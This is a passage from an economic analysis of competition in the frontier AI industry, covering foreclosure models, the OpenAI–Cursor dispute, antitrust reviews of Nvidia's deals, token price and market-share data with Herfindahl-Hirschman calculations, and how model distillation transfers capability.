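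OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what to train, what to release and what to charge, although their long spending commitments make it harder for them to leave their cloud providers. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, so if OpenAI built a model nobody else could match, Microsoft might be able to sell it too. Customers could then choose between two sellers, but both would be selling the same model, and there would be no additional independent developer.

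### When a supplier gains by harming its customers

Most of the large deals are vertical, so the main danger is vertical foreclosure, in which a company that controls an input puts rivals who need it at a disadvantage. It may refuse to sell, raise the price, or quietly supply a worse version. Besanson's model covers the last of these.

The model has one AI provider, which sells access to its models through an API and also runs its own application, such as a coding assistant. A number of independent developers run competing applications on the same models. The provider first sets the API price and the quality of service that it and its rivals will get, including speed, reliability and features. The rivals then decide whether to enter. Those that do invest in their applications and set their prices, and customers choose among them. The provider gains from giving its rivals worse service than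 itself when

α m s₀ (1 − s₀ + s) > pρη / q.

The left side is what the provider earns by winning customers for its own application. α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, m is the provider's profit per customer, s₀ is its market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the API income the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away. p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η measures how strongly entry responds to quality, and q is the quality that rivals receive, on a scale from 0 to 1.

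Suppose the provider has half the market and 20 rivals share the other half, so that s₀ is 0.5 and s is 0.025. Let α be 0.8 and m be 2, and take Besanson's standard values for the API side, 0.15 for p and 0.5 for both ρ and η. The left side is then 0.42. The provider profits most when the service it gives its rivals has a quality of about 0.18, which makes the right side about 0.20. The condition holds, and the provider gives its own application a quality of 0.40, more than twice what its rivals get.

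Besanson applies the model to four companies using figures from April 2026 and reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson gives no figure for Microsoft, which has the power to favour one supplier's models but had just opened its products to several.

The figure for Google does not follow from the inputs. With Besanson's profit margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals, the left side of the condition cannot exceed 0.084 at any market share, while the right side is about 0.19. The condition therefore fails, and Google would have no reason to discriminate. The problem seems to be the units of the margin. The model's pricing rule implies a margin of at least 1, and of 2 for a provider with half the market, whereas 0.4 looks like an ordinary accounting margin. Besanson presents the results as a rough comparison of risks rather than as estimates,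 but even the ranking needs to be recalculated.

A provider that earns most of its money from API customers has little to gain by driving them away, and Anthropic got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and API users. The exception is coding, where Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, competes with products that run on Claude. In April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring its own tool. In an extension of the model, a provider treats everyone equally until its rivals have built their products around its AI models and would find it expensive to leave, then lets the service deteriorate.

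Besanson's model has only one provider, while real application developers can choose among several. Besanson acknowledges this and expects foreclosure to matter less where software can easily send requests to another company's AI model. Events at Cursor soon tested that expectation.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the editor with models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said that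 Cursor would not get its future models.

OpenAI also sells a coding tool, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive tool. If OpenAI aimed to weaken Cursor, it was unlikely to succeed. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic announced within hours that it planned to add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, even though it also competes with Cursor. OpenAI stood to lose API income while its customers' programmers moved to Claude.

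OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Those terms fit OpenAI's stated worry, since SpaceX could otherwise use the outputs for distillation, but OpenAI could also have had a commercial motive. Cursor was in a strong position because other frontier developers were eager to replace OpenAI. A small start-up that needed an ability only one model had would have been in a much weaker position.

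### The case for allowing the deals

Companies that defend these deals usually argue that the smaller partner could not have continued alone, or could have done much less. xAI is the best example, because SpaceX's money may preserve a competitor that the industry would otherwise have lost. Bloomberg judged at the time that the merger made xAI a bigger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Poolside had a similar problem. According to a shareholder letter described in Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips, and it lost the cluster because it could not raise the money. The Nvidia deal did not solve this problem, because Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion licence fee on to its investors. The deal leaves it with $1 billion of new money, half of what it had needed for the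 cluster, and without many of its engineers. Any gain to competition will come from Nvidia, which may become a stronger developer of open-weight models.

For Cursor, the benefit of the purchase was access to chips. Cursor (2026) cited Grok 4.6, released two days before the purchase closed, as an early example of what it could build with SpaceX. The benefit is real, but SpaceX could have provided much of it without buying the company. The two had been training models together since April, and the $10 billion alternative would have let them continue while Cursor stayed independent.

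American merger law makes the same distinction. Authorities give weight to a merger's benefits only if the companies could not achieve them with less harm to competition. They accept the argument that a company would have failed anyway only if it cannot pay its debts or reorganise and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer. xAI might have come close to meeting that standard, but Poolside, in which Nvidia invested at a valuation of $12 billion, would not.

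Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now because they think early regulation could raise prices in the long run. However, their essay concerns competition between general-purpose models and deliberately leaves out vertical integration, whose effects they consider hard to predict. Their example is Google, which became a challenger to Nvidia by developing its own AI chips. Nvidia's deal with Groq had mixed effects. Nvidia brought a Groq-branded chip into full production by August 2026, as NVIDIA (2026) announced, but customers who want that chip now have to buy it from Nvidia, the company Groq was trying to challenge.

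### What the authorities have done

Companies must report large mergers to the US authorities in advance and then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further. A non-exclusive licence and a round of job offers do not normally have to be reported. But if companies structured a deal to avoid reporting it, officials may treat it as a merger.

The Justice Department is investigating how Nvidia structured its deal with Groq. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the case is difficult because merger law generally depends on who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence transfers no control. Nvidia can truthfully reply that Groq still exists and that engineers are free to change jobs, even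 though Groq may be unable to compete as it once did. The department could seek fines, but it is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the FTC, too, had begun to examine whether companies design these deals to escape review, according to *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese financial news report by 许. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have asked both authorities to investigate several of the deals as disguised mergers.

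The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave a clearer answer on the law much earlier. In September 2024 it decided that Inflection's team and know-how together amounted to a business, so Microsoft's hiring of the team counted as a merger. It then approved the deal because Inflection had very few UK users and was not a strong competitor. The decision closed the legal loophole in Britain but also exposed a weakness in merger review. An authority that judges a start-up by its current customers will nearly always find it unimportant, even if it might have built a frontier model later.

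The CMA also found that it could not review any of the cloud partnerships further. Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell below the size at which the law applies. Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the CMA concluded in March 2025 that this had never become control, so there was no new merger to examine.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger but lost the power to review it. Seven member states had asked it to take the case, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept merger cases from countries whose own laws did not cover them. The Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

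The largest open case is an ordinary acquisition, Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Most developers download open-weight models from Hugging Face's website, which hosts more than three million models and has over 18 million developers as users, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Followers that publish their weights depend on the site to reach users, and Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* reported in October that the Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point.

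鲍, summarising a Reuters report in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, writes that the US Justice Department officials asking about Hugging Face also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too. Such offers would let Nvidia use its strength in one market to take over another. The investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, and it may take years without leading to a lawsuit.

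Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip makers and cloud companies. As of late October, the Justice Department had not announced the second, more detailed request for information that usually comes before a challenge. The department could make Nvidia's promise binding much more easily before the deal closes, while it can still threaten to sue to block it.

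## What prices, entry and market shares show

Since 2024, new developers have become more common and prices have fallen, the opposite of what one would expect if mergers and rising costs were already closing the market. But businesses' spending has become more concentrated over the past year, and the available surveys disagree about which company receives most of it.

### The OECD's price-quality frontier

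According to the OECD, the number of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of language models rose from 22 to 453. The average number of models per developer therefore rose from about 2.4 to 9.6.

Many of these models are poor value, so the OECD's economists also identify which ones a sensible buyer might choose. Each month they score the language models available through an API, using a weighted index of common benchmarks, and compare the scores with the price per token. A model is on the AI Economic Frontier if no other model offers the same or better quality for less. The figures below are illustrative.

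| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 | Yes |
| B | 50 | $2 | Yes |
| C | 45 | $3 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 30 | $0.20 | Yes |

If each model comes from a different company, three developers are on the frontier, although D scores only half as high as A. A new model that scored 52 and cost $1 would remove B from the frontier but not A. Much of the turnover on the frontier, and of the rise from two developers to eight, could therefore come from competition among cheaper models.

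The OECD also tracks quality-adjusted prices, which measure what buyers pay for a given level of performance. These fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, use far more tokens than a person asking questions. The OECD warns that this could raise the effective cost of using AI even while token prices fall.

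### Who sold what in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what customers buy. It combines daily figures from OpenRouter with records of companies' use of models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and uses an index built from eight benchmarks to compare models of similar ability.

Researchers found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Only 10 of the 85 kept their models' weights private, and that number had not changed since April. Almost all the newcomers offered open-weight models. The number of inference providers, companies that run models for customers, grew even faster, from 27 to 90 in about a year. Most of them run open-weight models trained by others, so they add price competition but no independent developers.

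This competition is visible in how often prices change. Weighted by use, about 10.5% of prices for open-weight models changed in a typical week, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Developers of closed models usually kept the launch price for as long as they sold a model, and often charged the same for its successor.

Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models of equal measured ability. Price varied less with ability. A model that scored ten points higher on the index was roughly a third to two-thirds more expensive. Customers who paid several times as much for a closed model may have valued its reliability, its support or skills that the benchmarks don't measure, or distrusted the alternatives.

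Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, but in their weekly data the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. Much of that decline came from the success of one cheap closed model, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point in the year. But a new model often took its users from the same developer's previous one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. The top models can therefore all change even if most customers stay with the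 same company.

The Azure data suggest that few firms divide their work evenly among models. In mid-2025, about half the firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their use to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take to mean that they were mostly experimenting with the rest. However, Azure did not offer Anthropic's or Google's models at the time. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only one model, so the data probably overstate how many firms relied on one. The data also cannot show whether a firm would switch to a better model.

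Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis wrote a version based on OpenRouter data alone for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It keeps the findings on entry, turnover and the 90% price gap, as well as the estimate that the price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold. That fall is far larger than the OECD's 80%, mainly because the estimate tracks the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard, such as the ability of the original GPT-4. Few buyers stay with a 2023 standard. The average price per token that OpenRouter's users paid hardly changed during 2025 because they kept moving to better models.

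### Open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has since risen from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). This happened mainly because agents came to send most of the tokens and open-weight models became good enough to run those agents.

DeepSeek gained the most. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models held the top two places for five weeks in a row. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that they handled 80.5 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, in the week of 16 to 22 November. The three American models in the top nine together had 9%.

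Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. If they had 74% of spending and between 22% and 27% of tokens, customers paid about eight to ten times as much per token for them as for other models. The gap was especially clear in coding, the largest single use by spending, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money and second-placed Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, received 10%.

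The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, but developers did not cut their prices by that much. Agents repeatedly send a model the same instructions and files, and the inference provider can store these and charge about an eighth of the usual input price for them. The average price agents paid fell from $1.00 to $0.12 per million tokens. For people using the models directly, it fell from $0.82 to $0.41, which is probably closer to the underlying change.

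Total spending on OpenRouter still grew 8.4-fold over the same months, because customers bought 52 times as many tokens. Since early October, spending has grown more slowly than token use, and OpenRouter suggests businesses may have become more careful about costs.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all paid use of language models. It leaves out subscriptions, direct sales and most purchases through the large clouds. Its customers are mostly young companies and app developers, who can switch models by changing a line of code.

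Open-weight models have a much smaller share of use among larger businesses than on OpenRouter. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimates that they account for 19% of businesses' use and 4% of their spending. Their share of use rose from 11% a year earlier, and it has also risen on OpenRouter.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of very many tiny companies scores close to zero.

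Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest companies merge and keep all their customers, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. That number falls from about 3.3 to 2.9.

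The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. If a merger in such a market raises the index by more than 100 points, officials presume that it harms competition unless the companies can show otherwise.

The result depends on which sales count as a single market. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for each type of work on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two developers. Concentration was much lower for all uses combined, because different developers led in different types of work.

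### How concentrated spending was in 2026

No public source gives every developer's share of worldwide sales. Menlo's estimate of what businesses spend on APIs is probably the best substitute. It gives Anthropic 55% (up from 40% a year earlier), OpenAI 31% (up from 27%) and Google 9% (down from 21%). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

Another venture capital firm, a16z, which invests in OpenAI, found a different leader. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI at about 56% of large companies' spending on models. The 100 executives surveyed expected 2026 shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports. Anthropic's rapid growth during 2026 may have made those expectations out of date. But Menlo put OpenAI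 at only 27% in 2025, so the two firms disagreed before that growth. They surveyed different companies and did not count exactly the same spending.

The table applies the index to both estimates and to token use. Where the shares do not add up to 100%, the lower figure is calculated as if the rest were divided among very many developers, and the higher figure as if one developer held all of it.

| What the shares measure | Shares used | HHI |
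|---|---|---|
| Businesses' API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770–2,914 |
| Businesses' API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067–4,092 |
| Large companies' model spending, expected for 2026 (a16z) | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,457–3,578 |
| OpenRouter tokens, 16–22 November 2026 (陈) | DeepSeek at least 38%, Z.ai at least 6%, Tencent at least 5% | At least 1,500 |

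The two surveys have different leaders, but both show that spending is highly concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the effective number of equal-sized companies in the market fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 in one year. The token figure is a minimum because it counts only the models near the top of the ranking, and the same developers may have others further down.

Developers' own revenue figures are a useful check. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Even if all other developers together earned $10 billion from their models, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least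 2,840.

These two figures are not fully comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. Menlo's API figures also leave out consumers, who provide about half of OpenAI's revenue. The calculation omits Google because Alphabet earns money from Gemini partly by adding it to products such as search and office software, and that income is hard to separate.

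Estimates of the total AI market vary so widely that a company's market share based on any one of them would be almost meaningless. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would have 54% of the smallest total and about 1% of the largest.

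Even with accurate shares, the index would treat Google and Anthropic as unrelated competitors, although Google owns part of Anthropic. It would also miss developers' growing share of the applications built on their models. Menlo estimates that frontier developers' sales of coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while sales of all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The frontier developers' share therefore rose from a little under a quarter to about 70%. They also supply models to many of their rivals in this market.

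### Many entrants and a narrow top tier

The fixed cost in the entry model differs by level of ability. The cost of matching a two-year-old AI model falls quickly, so new developers keep entering at that level and competing on price. Only a few companies can afford to build the year's best model, so the total number of developers can grow while the number at the top stays the same or shrinks.

Many customers are also happy with models well behind the frontier, and developers can sustain a business by selling them. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on their ability index, when the best model scored over 0.7. For translation, the average score was only 0.32.

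Prices for the strongest models have not fallen to the same level. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists what American developers charged for a million tokens of output in July 2026. Meta charged $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI charged $6 for one version of GPT-5.6 and $30 for a stronger version, and Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Mythos 5.

Customers may have good reason to pay the higher price, because the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails. Suppose a cheap model costs $5 per million tokens, uses two million on each attempt and succeeds one time in four. It needs four attempts on average, so a finished task costs $40. A model that costs $25 per million tokens, uses one million on each attempt and succeeds five times in six costs $30 per finished task. If somebody has to check every failed attempt,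 the cheap model costs even more. For a simple task that both models get right the first time, the cheap model would cost much less.

Even the leading developers face price competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, so Anthropic faced some pressure on prices but was far from a price war.

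### Why a large share of revenue is not a capability monopoly

Market share can reveal little about capability, as translation on OpenRouter illustrates. Translation was the most concentrated kind of work Demirer and colleagues studied, yet customers used weaker models for it than for anything else. Dozens of developers could have supplied a translation model. The leader had most of the work because customers preferred its combination of price and quality, and they could have switched if it had tried to impose terms they disliked.

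The same may be true of Anthropic's 55% of business API spending. Spending data only show which model customers chose. To find out whether they have a real choice, one would have to test whether a rival's model could complete the tasks they use Claude for.

Large shares can also shrink quickly. According to Menlo, Google's share of business API spending fell from 21% to 9% in one year. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time that year. One day on a small platform is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it shows that some customers can move their spending between developers.

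Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. These results do not suggest that either leader can charge what it likes. But a company might accept losses for years, hoping to outlast its rivals, so current losses do not rule out a later monopoly.

These figures would also not reveal a capability monopoly based on a model that a developer kept for its own research. The developer's older models might meanwhile face strong competition, and the HHI could even be falling.

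Revenue matters more as a possible cause of a capability monopoly, because it can pay for computing power that rivals cannot afford. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so its sales must keep growing to cover these commitments. If sales grow enough, Anthropic could turn its lead in sales into a lead in computing power, but if cheaper models take its customers first, the commitments could become a serious burden.

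## How distillation transfers capability, and how much

No follower could make spending commitments on the scale of Anthropic's $895 billion, but followers can benefit from some of the leaders' spending by training their own models on the output of a leader's model. How much they gain depends largely on how much of the leader's model they can see and how good their own models already are.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

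Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The three Google researchers wanted to compress models that were too large and slow to serve to many users.

A model that chooses among several options first gives each one a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's score for option i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all the options. T is the temperature, which is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and has only three options.

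| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| banana | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A student model trained only on the correct answer would learn that Canberra is right and that Sydney and banana are equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than banana. At temperature 1, the probabilities of wrong answers are often too small to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models.

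The student has its own scores, and the same formula turns them into its probabilities, qᵢ(T). Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −w T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ(T) − (1 − w) log q_c(1).

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second term falls as the student gives the correct answer, c, a higher probability at the normal temperature. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts, and the first usually has to count for much more. A higher temperature, T, weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so multiplying that term by T² compensates.

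Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected the smaller network's tendency to predict 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, presumably because the large network's probabilities had shown how much other digits resembled a 3.

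### Training on the teacher's text

A language model makes this kind of choice at every token, so a developer that owns both models can match their probabilities each time. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model because APIs hide the next-token probabilities (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023).

An outsider can instead train the student to make the teacher's written answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

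L = −Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where p_S is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. Developers use the same loss to train models on answers written by people. A newsletter article, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers the term "synthetic data" for this method, but most people now call it distillation.

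On average, this loss pushes the student towards the same probabilities as Hinton's method at temperature 1, but far less efficiently. In the example above, the teacher would write "banana" about once in 420 answers, so an outsider would have to collect thousands of them to learn how unlikely "banana" was.

A teacher that writes out its reasoning gives the student much more to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on full reasoning with students trained only on final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% when trained on the reasoning and 6.1% when trained on answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the teacher's reasoning, because a student trained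 only on answers learns to answer without reasoning first. Still, the gap helps explain why OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from users.

### Having the teacher grade the student

A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that such a student learns in situations the teacher tends to reach, which may differ from the ones the student reaches itself. One early error can put the student in a situation unlike those it was trained on, where it makes more errors.

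Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher reads each one and gives its own probabilities for what should have come next at every token. For an answer of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ D(p_T ‖ p_S), where D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σₖ p_T(k) log [p_T(k) / p_S(k)].

D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token, p_S, are from the teacher's, p_T, and is zero when they agree. Training averages the loss over many prompts and many of the student's answers. In tests on summarising, translation and arithmetic, students improved about twice as much as they did with older forms of distillation.

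The method also takes less computing power than reinforcement learning, in which a model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models says that a student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while a student trained on the teacher's text scored 55.0%. The method used a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports a similar tenfold saving at Thinking Machines Lab.

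The teacher's grading mostly strengthens what the student can already do. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that the training signal for each token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. Other things being equal, a token at 0.1% gets a hundredth of the signal of a token at 10%, so a single training step can hardly introduce an idea entirely new to the student.

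The Apple researchers also measured whether the teacher's corrections pointed towards right answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a small Qwen3 student answering reading questions, the average was 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on right ones. Both figures are close to zero, which suggests that many corrections concerned matters such as wording. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher has to reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities the student has not already met in training.

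The method requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, so a follower can use it in this form only with an open-weight teacher. The follower can still use a closed model to grade the student's answers and treat the grades as rewards. For some purposes, an open-weight model may be a more useful teacher than a slightly better closed one.

### What imitation achieved in 2023

By early 2023, several groups had trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of text.

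Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered its score from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Training the original model instead on about 6,000 examples resembling the test questions raised its score from 20 to 27, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

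The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model (the model produced by pretraining) than from more imitation.

They also acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods. Their largest dataset was small by later standards and consisted of ordinary conversations, which contain little step-by-step reasoning.

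### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The report describes the method as ordinary training on text, which an outsider could also do, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as matching R1's probabilities.

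The table gives percentages of correct answers. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
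| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The smallest student beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME, 28.9% to 16.0%, but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond to Claude's 65.0%. It had learned a way of working through contest mathematics without acquiring a larger model's scientific knowledge. The base model mattered too. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat a Llama student more than twice its size.

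In DeepSeek's most important comparison, shown in the last row, the company trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. The resulting model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version, even though its training used far more computing power.

Distillation can work with few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 920 of R1's solutions. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.8% to 61.2%, while three models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The 920 prompts included problems from earlier AIME contests, which may have helped, but the distilled model also scored highest on AIME 2025, with 50.0% against 33.3% for the best of the others.

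The model can't have learned much mathematics from 920 solutions. The base model could already solve 46.9% of AIME 2024 problems at least once when given eight attempts at each. R1's examples probably taught it to apply its existing knowledge more reliably. This fits the 2023 results, where imitation failed to teach LLaMA new facts.

### Controlled experiments in 2026

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested whether the strongest teacher is always the best. They trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text, then used each to help pretrain the same 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from a mixture of the real text and the teacher's probabilities.

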